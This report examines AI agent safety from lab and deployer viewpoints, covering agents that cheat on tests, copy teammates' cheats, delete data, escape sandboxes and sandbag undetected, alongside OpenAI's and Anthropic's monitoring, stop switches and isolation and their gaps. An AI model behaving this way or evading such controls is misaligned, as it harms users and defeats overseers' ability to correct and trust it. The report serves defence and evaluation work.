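Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* presents 3,607 user reports of misbehaving agents from sites such as GitHub and Hacker News. A language model sorted the reports, and nobody has verified them. About 79% describe no real damage or a loss that the user could recover. Another 17% describe a loss that took real effort or money to recover, and 3.4%, or 121 reports, describe irreversible or critical harm. People don't post about every minor annoyance, so the true share of trivial cases is probably higher.

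Failures that are trivial for each company can still be expensive in total. Suppose an agent wastes $500 of staff time once a month at each of 200,000 companies. The total cost is $1.2 billion a year, but each company loses only $6,000 and has little reason to report it. The lab is in the best position to notice because it hears from customers everywhere. OpenAI found the common cause of the GPT-5.6 deletions by comparing separate complaints, though its framework didn't require it to.

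### Agents that learn from each other

The agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated over a channel nobody had set up for them. An experiment suggests that authorised channels can cause problems too, even when nobody forges a message.

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents across six frontier models. The agents could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions, some of which used a cheat to pass an automated check. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the record showed that the cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated. Even after an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated.

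The effect also carried over to new work. When agents started a fresh problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

The absolute cheating rates probably depend on the set-up. A third of agents cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy, when the instructions told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted. The comparisons are more convincing because some of the experiments changed only the label on the cheat. If the support company ever runs several coding agents on one repository, it should remove any rejected shortcut from the material they read and keep a copy where only people can see it, because marking the shortcut "rejected"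 may not be enough to stop agents from copying it.

### Drift through memory

Chu sorted 116 papers on agent security by the part of the system they concern and by how long the threat takes to appear. None of the benchmarks in the survey tested threats that build up across sessions. Without one that does, a vendor that claims to have solved the problem has no standard way to show it. Chu did all the sorting alone. The search ended in April 2026, so newer benchmarks may exist.

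Attacks on memory already work well in research settings. Chu cites MINJA, an attack that planted false memories through ordinary queries 98.2% of the time. An attacker who can only write to a support inbox has that kind of access. OWASP's advice to let unverified memories expire would help against such attacks.

Filters and lab tests can miss a note that was true when the agent wrote it but has since become outdated. For example, a support agent might record that engineers can safely reset a certain test database. Three months later, the company starts using that database for a customer trial, and nobody updates the note. No attacker planted the note, so a filter would find nothing suspicious in it, and the lab could not have tested for a change the company made later. The company would have to review the agent's notes whenever its systems change.

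### What a test can miss

Under OpenAI's framework, testers who are concerned about sandbagging, or underperformance on tests, should find a way to draw out the model's full ability or else assume a cautious upper bound. This works for ability because a lab can treat a model as more dangerous than it appeared. It works much less well for conduct, because a lab that assumed the worst about how a model behaves outside tests would never release one.

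Tests can also overstate a model's capability. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, warns that this can happen when a model cheats, and that cheating can mislead users when success is hard to verify. A deployer with five hand-written test cases has the same problem on a smaller scale. If the agent can read the tests, a pass may show only that it has learned what they check.

Tools can give an agent abilities that neither the lab nor the deployer has tested. OpenAI describes its Critical rating for Astra in terms of what the model can do "with the right tools and access". The lab tests with the best harness it has, but it cannot try every customer's private data and equipment. A deployer can list what each tool does and still miss what the tools make possible together. A tool that searches a company's code for flaws and a tool that runs commands on its servers may each be harmless alone,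 but an agent with both might be able to find a flaw and exploit it.

### Two objections

OWASP's list covers misbehaving models as well as outside attacks. At the launch, Sotiropoulos and colleagues described rogue agents in terms of misalignment, concealment and self-directed action. The security company Aikido illustrates the rogue agents entry with an agent that deletes backups to cut costs. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide* adds agents that collude or copy themselves.

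This is a good reason to mark those rows "partly" rather than "absent", but the entry is of limited use before launch. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10* explains that the entry concerns what an agent does once its behaviour has begun to diverge. The controls that OWASP lists for it, such as a stop switch, limit the damage from then on. Divergence is also hard to detect. Snyk's *Rogue agents* notes that each action may look reasonable by itself, so a rule that checks one action at a time can miss a harmful pattern. Concealment makes detection harder, and 25 of 44 cases in *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue of agents that clearly acted against their users' intentions, involved both overreach and deception.

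The labs' frameworks were never meant to cover ordinary accidents, so it would be unfair to fault OpenAI's for failing to protect a reservation database. A rule that covered every lost file would also make the serious warnings harder to notice. But no other rule with the same force covers the smaller harms. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6, for example, no threshold set how much unwanted deletion was too much. A customer who hears that a model passed the lab's safety framework may also assume that someone has judged it fit for ordinary work, which the framework does not assess.

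### What deployers cannot see

A deployer could fill some of these gaps if vendors published what they know. Staufer and colleagues looked for that information about the 30 agents in their index. They chose these from 95 candidates, keeping agents that could do most of a task independently, were widely used or came from an important developer, and needed no engineering skill to set up. Twelve were chat products with tools, five worked mainly through a browser or computer interface, and 13 automated business workflows.

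The researchers filled in 45 fields for each agent from public material, and a second person checked every entry. They ran no safety tests of their own. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the results, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments.

They found no information for 227 of the 1,350 fields. Of the 240 safety fields, 135 were blank. If both counts treat blanks the same way, 56% of the safety fields were empty, compared with about 8% of the rest. Companies were evidently much more willing to describe what their agents could do than how they had checked them.

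The 25 agents without published internal safety tests and the 21 without documented isolation fit this pattern. A customer who wants to complete a checklist item on either has to ask the vendor, and a small company may get no better response than the researchers did.

The index leaves out tools that only write code, such as GitHub Copilot, and covers nothing after 2025. It therefore has less information about coding agents, which caused most of the deletions in Cyera's collection. Unlike someone who buys a finished product, the 40-person company built its own agent, so it can inspect the harness and permissions, but it depends on others for evidence about the model.

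### The choice of model

OWASP's list and most of the shorter checklists don't address which model to deploy, though evidence from December 2026 suggests that this is one of the deployer's more important decisions. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results from 17 safety benchmarks, one of which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them.

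The cheating benchmark in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) has 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a storage area that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report. Ordinary businesses have had similar accidents.

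| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (SpaceXAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The figures for the Claude models and Grok come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) ("OpenAI and Anthropic AI agents cheat far less than competitors"), which also reports that open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among the worst. With so few scenarios, the difference between 0.8% and 1.1% may be chance, but the difference between 0.8% and 62.8% can't be. The developer's name doesn't reliably predict a model's rate, since Google's models range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

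These rates come from tasks that gave the agent an opportunity to cheat, so they don't predict how often it will cheat in ordinary work. Suppose the support company handles 5,000 tickets a year and one in 20 gives the agent such an opportunity. At the benchmark's rates, the agent would cheat on about two tickets a year with GPT-6.2 Astra, 20 with Gemini 4 Neon and 157 with Gemini 3.8 Flash. An engineer who reviews every proposed change might catch both of Astra's bad fixes, but would probably miss some of Flash's 157.

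Models also differ in how well they resist attack. In Gray Swan's public contest in November, participants broke the safeguards of GPT-6.1 Terra in 0.3% of attempts and those of Nemotron 3.5 Super VL in 11.4%. A deployer who chooses a model only for its price or coding ability may give up more protection than a filter would add.

It is less certain how well small-scale cheating predicts serious misbehaviour. The headline of Cawley (2026), *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, presents such cheating as a warning sign for higher-stakes settings. InternetUA mentions supporting Anthropic research from August, in which models that learned to cheat during training went on to worse behaviour.

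But a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on another. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that an earlier version of Astra, the model at the top of Gray Swan's ranking, carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-5.5. In OpenAI's simulation of the Hugging Face incident, Astra had done much better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Both sets of tests ran without some of the usual safeguards, but they used different scenarios, and that difference is enough to reverse the order of the two models.

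A deployer should therefore give most weight to the tests closest to the job. For the support agent, those are tests of cheating on ordinary tasks and resistance to prompt injection, and Gray Swan has a benchmark for each. How well a model refuses to help with biological weapons matters a great deal to the lab that releases it, but the company can learn almost nothing from that about whether its customer database is safe.

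## What have the labs taken from ordinary security practice?

After the break-ins of summer 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic tightened their procedures for training and testing unreleased models. Most of the changes would be familiar to anyone who has used a security checklist. In October, OpenAI listed weak access controls among the security problems that have persisted for decades.

| Measure | Lab | Ordinary equivalent |
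|---|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for code that models write | Both | Sandbox |
| No live internet in frontier training | OpenAI | Egress control |
| Fewer accounts with standing access | Both | Least privilege |
| Models that attack the lab's own sandboxes | Both | Penetration testing |
| A check that the sandbox is offline before each test | Anthropic | Configuration check before launch |
| A deadline for deciding whether to stop a run | OpenAI | Incident-response plan |
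| Control Room, a central halt system | OpenAI | Stop switch |
| Reviews between research, internal use and release | OpenAI | Staged rollout with sign-off |
| Safety cases for training | OpenAI | Safety cases in aviation and nuclear power |
| Monitoring of a model's written reasoning | Both | None |
| Detectors that read a model's internal activity | OpenAI | None |

The incidents were not the only cause. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), OpenAI told reporters that its safeguards were not a direct reaction to the Hugging Face attack specifically. Anthropic had begun much of its security work in April.

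### Fewer ways out

After the attack, OpenAI first paused frontier models in any research job that could run code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a narrower way to run code, then checked the remaining jobs one by one. By 18 August, it required a stronger sandbox for any job that ran model-written code. It had also designed new network controls so that one compromised job or service could not by itself open a path to the internet, as the package service had done in July.

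OpenAI also removed shared services that might be vulnerable and cut standing privileges (permissions that never expire), much as the six cyber agencies advise deployers to do.

In October, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described an offline environment for training and testing. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes three-stage safety measures for AI in development"), lists three barriers: a sandbox that limits what the model may do, a virtual machine around the job, and a boundary that cuts the whole group of computers off from the internet. The boundary is the strictest form of egress control because it permits no outside addresses.

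OpenAI then had its strongest models try to break out. They found ways to escape hardened virtual machines, reach the internet and communicate between tasks that should have been isolated. Companies have long hired people to attack their systems like this, but a model can do it continuously. The tests were worth running, though they can't prove that no holes remain. A model that deliberately held back would also leave holes unreported, and when OpenAI's testers told Astra to underperform, it did so undetected.

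In an earlier effort that began in April, Anthropic moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Anthropic reduced the number of accounts with standing access to model weights or customer data, blocked outbound traffic from its computing clusters by default, and made internal services verify each other's identity. But none of these measures could isolate the test machines at Irregular, the outside company whose environment was connected to the internet by mistake.

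Anthropic has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to running them in a sandbox that connects only to the model's own API, keeping the API keys outside the sandbox, and verifying this setup before every evaluation. Testers are also asked to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real test starts, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds.

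Two of the practices are less familiar. Testers should confirm that each task is solvable in principle, because agents that can't finish a task tend to look for other routes. They should also phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than claims, such as "You do not have internet access", because an instruction still applies if the network is misconfigured. Anthropic had given Claude a claim of this kind that turned out to be false.

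Isolation does not help when a test needs the internet. On 4 August, AISI reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test that deliberately gave it internet access. For such tests, Anthropic plans to work with evaluators to find out whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that goes outside its scope.

### Who may stop a run

In June, OpenAI's on-call staff let the test run continue after an alert. The rule OpenAI announced in August makes that decision harder to defend. When the monitoring system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. If they can't conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity.

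Companies with on-call engineers often have similar rules, since an engineer woken at night needs to know in advance what they may switch off. The useful part of OpenAI's version is that, by default, staff no longer have to prove that something is wrong before they stop a run.

Within weeks, on 20 September, an agent in a training exercise got round the network restrictions and sent a question to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, the monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. Either the alert did not fall under the 30-minute rule, or staff missed the deadline, or they decided in time and then struggled to shut the job down. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent layers.

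The system announced in OpenAI's *Control Room* in November would help only with the last of those explanations. It tracks research jobs centrally and halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) ("OpenAI deploys an AI 'control room'"), a person or monitor marks a job as stopped, and when the job next asks the model for output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses the request. The delay arises because that software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is trying to shorten the delay.

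The check happens where the model runs, so it works even if a researcher's program has no stop function. Like Microsoft's policy gate, it fails closed. If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the software refuses all requests from the jobs it covers.

This kind of stop switch halts the model's output but doesn't necessarily stop a program the agent has already started, so the sandbox still matters. Thirty-five seconds would also have been too slow to stop the PocketOS agent, which deleted a database in nine seconds, though it is fast compared with the 13 hours that OpenAI's agents spent breaking into Hugging Face.

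### How the staged monitoring works

OpenAI's new monitoring starts with activation classifiers, small detectors that run on every token the model writes and look for warning signs in the numbers it computes while producing that token. When a classifier raises a concern, it passes the case to automated investigators, which use more computing power at each stage. The investigators check the agent's tool calls, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for signs of problems such as data theft, destructive behaviour or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system raising a concern.

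Security teams have long used automatic filters to decide which events human analysts should review. The labs have taken up this staged approach but apply it to new kinds of evidence. An ordinary monitoring tool can record that a program opened a file or contacted an address, but it can't detect the plan beforehand. Chain-of-thought monitoring can sometimes find such a plan in the model's written reasoning, and activation classifiers might detect a problem that the model never writes down. A company that rents a closed model can't build activation classifiers for it, because the model's internal activity never leaves the lab or its hosting provider.

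OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing power used to run the monitored models, not to the company's whole computing budget. The figure varies a lot between jobs. At that rate, if running the agents in a training job costs $10 million, monitoring them would cost about $2 million.

Monitoring in stages keeps the cost down. Suppose the detectors cost 2% as much as running the model, and a full investigation costs as much as the activity it examines. Investigating everything would more than double the total cost, but investigating only the most suspicious 18% of activity would keep the overhead to 20%. The drawback is that activity the detectors miss never reaches the later stages.

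An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would not pass the cost directly to customers, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Customers may still be affected indirectly if releases come later or prices rise.

Anthropic's new classifier for its own tests blocks an action before the tool call runs if a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gets internet access. It also ends the task and alerts a person. Ending a test run on a false alarm does little harm, so automatic stopping makes more sense here than for a customer's long job. Anthropic also extended its after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It ran automated monitors over transcripts of recent evaluations and found several configuration mistakes that models had exploited, but no case where this had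 compromised an outside system.

### Monitoring a model that is still learning

Training creates a problem that ordinary security teams don't have. If a model receives a lower reward whenever a monitor catches it misbehaving, it may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Anthropic therefore modified its classifier before using it in training. For the same reason, Anthropic tries not to train on a model's written reasoning, but this spring it found that it had done so by accident in a fraction of its runs.

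Anthropic responded in April by freezing all changes to its production training environments for about a month and rebuilding the review process. Software companies have long used similar freezes before important releases. The review flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and each flagged environment had to be fixed before it could return. But human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so flawed environments remained in use.

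An experiment suggests this work matters for containment too. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where it could cheat. In simulations, that model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less.

### From research to release

In November, OpenAI divided a model's life into research, internal use and release, with a safety review between stages. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't yet trust alignment alone to prevent harm. Before staff can use the model outside the isolated environment, OpenAI tests how the model behaves and how easily monitors can follow its reasoning. Some of these tests replay records of past work in Codex.

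Internal use is a large step because the model may now have access to the internet, the company's Slack messages and its source code. OpenAI requires auto-review by default for staff who use Codex at this stage. Release adds more evaluations, a system card and, for the most capable models, outside testing.

Software companies have long moved products from development to a test environment and then to live use. Unfinished software is usually harmless, but a half-trained frontier model may be more dangerous than the released version because it hasn't finished its safety training and researchers may run it in very large groups. OpenAI gave the example of 10,000 agents working together on a famous mathematics problem. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) likewise warns that risks now appear during development and that progress has outpaced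 several practices for managing them.

The reviews are meant to lead towards safety cases. *Safety Cases for Frontier AI* notes that these are already common in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI's September guidelines for safety cases in training cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents.

OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors, because each new level of capability brings behaviour nobody has seen before. OpenAI's reviews also go to its own advisory group, with oversight from a board committee, whereas a nuclear operator usually has to satisfy a regulator. A safety case would still be useful, because staff would have to write down their assumptions, which someone else could check later.

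### Investigators from outside

After the Hugging Face attack, METR asked labs to keep systematic records of serious incidents and to let independent researchers lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. This resembles accident investigation in aviation, where the airline doesn't make the final finding on why its plane crashed. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants these investigations to establish which safeguards were active, whether the agents deceived people or colluded, which parts of training encouraged the behaviour, and whether the lab's planned fixes would address the cause.

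Investigators would need to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. In the most thorough inquiries, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR's own six-day visit to OpenAI, which left out the company's safeguards, fell well short of this.

OpenAI began a broader programme in November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations whose staff will have access to some internal material. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that six Apollo people will spend four months examining whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such attempts. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that OpenAI's monitors may have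 missed. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

The fourth, Transluce, will spend six weeks from early December reviewing OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception and reward hacking. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. Transluce takes no payment and controls its report's conclusions. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and may ask Transluce to redact confidential material. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused and whether the restrictions affected its conclusions, and the board's safety committee will receive the full report.

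The terms bar Transluce from publishing results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the exercise, because a model of that kind did most of the damage at Hugging Face. The board committee will see those findings, but customers and the public won't.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish their findings. Security researchers commonly give software vendors this time. The delay is reasonable for a flaw that attackers could use, but less so for a finding that a model deceives its users, since customers could act on that warning immediately.

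In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to give outside evaluators the same level of access as employees, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge. Transluce says its access is not comparable to that, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agrees that it does not meet the pledge but welcomes the choice of assessors and OpenAI's decision to invite them when it had no obligation to. This view seems fair for a first pilot. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a deeper assessment in early 2027, which will be a better test of the pledge.

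### Do the new measures work?

Most of the evidence so far comes from the labs. In one test, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal sessions in which a model had misbehaved, with a new monitoring system added. The system caught considerably more of the bad actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones it missed to be low severity. But the test used known cases, and OpenAI graded the results itself.

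The September leak is better evidence because nobody staged it. The monitoring system detected one agent's message to a chatbot within 15 minutes. In July, OpenAI took about a week to learn that hundreds of its agents had attacked another company. Detection has evidently improved a great deal, but the isolation had a gap two months after the attack, and people were still slow to stop the job.

Some of the labs' own staff doubt that such measures will be enough. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Mills's sources, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates, described models far more capable than anything on sale, some of which were hard or even impossible to contain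 or control during internal tests. Staff were debating whether to keep future models for internal use, sell narrower products with limited access, or stop training more powerful models.

More than two dozen sources is a lot for a story like this, but we can't tell from that what share of staff agree, and the most worried people may have been the most willing to talk. Some insiders thought the problems could be fixed. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The summer's incidents support that second point, since OpenAI never intended to release the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

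## What can deployers take from the labs' frameworks?

The 40-person company can't pause a training run, but like a lab, it has to decide, on a smaller scale, whether a system is safe enough for a stated use. Four of the labs' habits need no special equipment. A deployer can state in advance what would change its decision, measure both what the agent does and what its permissions allow, justify its conclusion with evidence and have someone sign it, and review the decision when the model, tools or permissions change.

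### Habits that need no lab

Once an agent is useful, people find it easy to explain away a bad result, so it helps to write down beforehand which results would count against it. OpenAI had defined its Critical threshold before Astra existed, which made the rating harder to avoid. Anthropic was less clear about its biology tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed that the model had not reached the next threshold but complained that Anthropic hadn't made clear what score would have. The support company could decide before launch to switch the agent off the first time the agent uses a credential nobody gave it.

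A deployer can work out the worst an agent could do from its list of permissions, but needs the logs to see what it tries to do. If an agent tries to delete a table every week and the cloud provider refuses each time, no harm results, but something is wrong with the model, the prompt or the job. Anthropic's search for break-ins is a good example of how to check logs without reading all of them. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Claude read only the transcripts in which an automatic scan had found signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. A deployer could search each week's logs for refused calls, unfamiliar addresses and mentions of keys, and have a model read those sessions. An engineer should also read a few sessions at random, since Anthropic's first search missed one of its four incidents.

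The labs' safety arguments are long but simple in form. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) makes its case on misalignment in eight numbered claims, followed by the limitations and an overall assessment. The numbering lets a sceptical reader point to the claim they doubt. Anthropic also makes separate arguments for reversible and irreversible harm, and a small company should do the same because it can tolerate many reversible mistakes.

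Someone then has to accept the risk that remains. At OpenAI, the chief executive does this. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a guide written with the consulting firm Capgemini, requires approval from both the owner of the deployment and a risk owner. At the support company, the engineer who built the agent should not be the only person who signs off.

The decision needs another review when the model changes, because newer models aren't safer in every way. Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.8 somewhat less robust than Opus 4.7 against prompt injection, although added safeguards closed the gap. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 and is much less likely than recent models to take actions that are hard to reverse. But *Anthropic Publishes Prompting Guidance For Claude Opus 5.5* (Southern, 2026) reports that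 Anthropic, in its guide to the new model, asks developers to retest their effort settings, which affect how much work the model puts into a task. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* also covers differences in unattended work and refusals, both of which matter for an agent that answers tickets overnight.

### A one-page safety case for the support agent

Suppose the company has made the changes from its checklist review and has finally practised restoring its database. It now has to decide whether the agent may go live. Its safety case could fit on one page:

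| Part | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Claim | For six months, the agent may read tickets and logs, propose code changes and send template replies. A failure is unlikely to cost more than $10,000, and the company can restore the customer database if a failure damages it. |
| Argument | (1) The agent can't change live data, because its account can only read logs. (2) It can't send data to an address of its choosing. (3) Its code reaches customers only after an engineer approves it. (4) If a bad change gets through, the company can restore the previous night's backup. |
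| Evidence | (1) An engineer tried to delete a test table with the agent's account, and the cloud provider refused. (2) Test messages to outside addresses failed. (3) A reviewer caught nine of ten faulty changes that a colleague had planted. (4) A full restore took three hours. In addition, the agent handled 300 past tickets without a failure. |
| Remaining risk | A reviewer may approve a faulty change. A customer may get a wrong reply. A restore loses up to a day of new data. Up to about 1% of runs may fail. |
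| Triggers for a new review | A new model, tool, permission or type of data; any attempt to get round a restriction; six failures in one week; the end of the six months. |
| Signed by | The head of operations, who did not build the agent |

The first two steps of the argument are the strongest, because software outside the model enforces them. The third is much weaker, because a reviewer who catches nine of ten planted faults could still have a true miss rate of up to about 39%, at 95% confidence. The company therefore needs the fourth step, and dropping the backups because the reviewers seem careful would be a mistake.

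Deployers would benefit from planting faults of their own. To counter approval fatigue, the World Economic Forum recommends rotating approvers and running regular exercises with cases whose right answer is known. A company could plant one faulty change a month to check whether its reviewers still read the changes they approve.

A safety case can become paperwork as easily as a checklist can. The best protection is to make every piece of evidence a dated test with a result, which anyone who doubts it can repeat. The three-hour restore meets that standard, while a statement that "we have backups" would not.

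### How much 300 clean trials prove

If an agent fails in a fraction *p* of its runs and the runs are independent, the chance of 300 runs without a failure is (1 − *p*)^300, which is about 5% when *p* is 1%. After 300 runs without a failure, the company can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. More generally, after *n* runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/*n*.

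The agent handles about 5,000 tickets a year, or about 200 runs a week if a typical ticket takes two runs. A 1% failure rate would mean about two failures a week, or 100 a year. The true rate may be far lower, but 300 clean trials aren't enough to show that. To show with the same confidence that the agent fails less than once a year, the company would need about 31,000 clean trials, which is three years of normal work. The lab would probably have replaced the model several times by then.

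Testing can limit how often the agent is likely to fail, but the company also has to limit the damage each failure can do. If each failure wastes $50 of staff time, 100 failures a year cost $5,000, which the company can afford. But if the agent can also delete the customer database, and one failure in 100 does that, the company would lose its database about once a year on average at the same failure rate. The 300 clean trials would look the same in both cases. It makes sense to test until the common failures have shown up, then put the remaining effort into limiting the damage from rare ones.

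The calculation works only if the trials resemble the real job. The company should draw the tickets at random from recent months, without leaving out the awkward ones, and run them in a copy of its systems. Running 30 tickets ten times each does not give 300 independent trials. If one trial fails, the upper limit rises to about 1.6%. If the engineer then changes the prompt to fix that failure, the company needs fresh tickets, because passing the old ones may show only that the fix works on those tickets.

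The company can also learn little about attacks from past tickets, since few of them are malicious and attackers choose what to send. It should test the agent on malicious tickets separately and treat the result as a list of weaknesses to fix. It can't use that result to predict how often the agent will fail against next month's attackers.

The company can use the same arithmetic to decide when to pause the agent. If the true failure rate were 1%, six or more failures would occur in fewer than 2% of weeks. Six in one week is therefore good evidence that something has changed since the trials, and the company should find out what before letting the agent continue.

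### How to read a system card

A lab can run far more tests than a deployer, and it publishes many of the results in its system cards. But one card can contain very different rates for the same danger. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, gives these results for prompt injection against Fable 5.1:

| Test | Successful attempts without added safeguards | Successful attempts with them | Scenarios broken at least once with them |
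|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks from Gray Swan's public contests, one try | 0.1% | Not given | Not given |
| Coding, older automated attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger automated attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 0.07% | 0.07% | 2 of 14 |
| Web browsing | 2.64% | 0% | 0 of 110 |

A deployer should start with the test closest to the agent's job. The support agent reads strangers' text and writes code, so the coding results matter most, and the perfect browsing score is much less relevant. The browsing score is also limited evidence of safety, because even with no successful attacks in 110 scenarios, an attacker might still be able to break up to 2.7% of similar ones. The testers had also developed the attacks against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7.

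The results also depend on the attacker. Gray Swan trained its automated attackers on the same 40 coding scenarios it used for the test, then gave them 200 tries at each. Anthropic considers this much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, because a real attacker doesn't know the target's set-up and risks detection with every attempt. That is a fair assessment for most deployments, but for an open support inbox the last column matters more than the rate per attempt.

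The safeguards in the coding tests were probes that inspect tool output before the model acts on it, and Anthropic runs these in many of its own products. The browsing test used auto mode, which adds a check on the agent's actions. If the company builds its own harness, it should assume that the figures measured without safeguards apply until it confirms which protections it gets.

The model named on the card may not be the one that answers. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request to Fable 5.1, the older Claude Opus 4.8 can answer instead. In the stronger coding test, this happened to about 64% of requests. All the successful attacks came through Opus 4.8, with none among the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A company that pays for Fable 5.1 because it resists attacks should check its logs to see how often Opus 4.8 answers instead.

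System cards also cover destructive actions. *Reckless Agentic Behavior* summarises part of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview. On a test of destructive actions in live systems, the model failed 0.8% of the time, compared with 8.2% for Opus 4.6, the model that deleted PocketOS's database. But when testers restarted Mythos Preview partway through Claude Code sessions, it acted destructively in 18–25% of cases, compared with 40–48% for Opus 4.6. Both tests rank the models in the same order, so they can help a company choose between the two, but the rates differ too much between tests to predict how often the company's own agent will delete something. Anthropic urged early users not to run Mythos Preview unmonitored where a reckless action could cause hard-to-reverse harm, and that advice is more useful to a deployer than the rates from either test.

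### Why the rates may not carry over

An attack success rate in a system card applies to the particular combination of model, harness, settings and attacker tested. Against Claude Opus 5, Gray Swan's older coding attacker succeeded in 2.68% of attempts and the stronger one in 90.93%, on the same 40 scenarios with no added safeguards. The rate also varies with the kind of tool the model uses. VentureBeat reported that attacks on Claude Opus 4.6 never succeeded in a restricted coding environment, but that 17.8% of single attempts succeeded when the model operated a computer through its screen. Over 200 attempts, the chance of at least one success in the computer-use setting was 78.6%.

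Benchmarks change too. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* gave Opus 5's failure rate on Gray Swan's benchmark as 2.0% after 15 attempts. The later card for Fable 5.1 put the figure at 4.8%, after Gray Swan had added new scenarios and attacks. Gray Swan also found that some runs in earlier cards had used the wrong reasoning setting, so a deployer should look for corrections before relying on an old figure.

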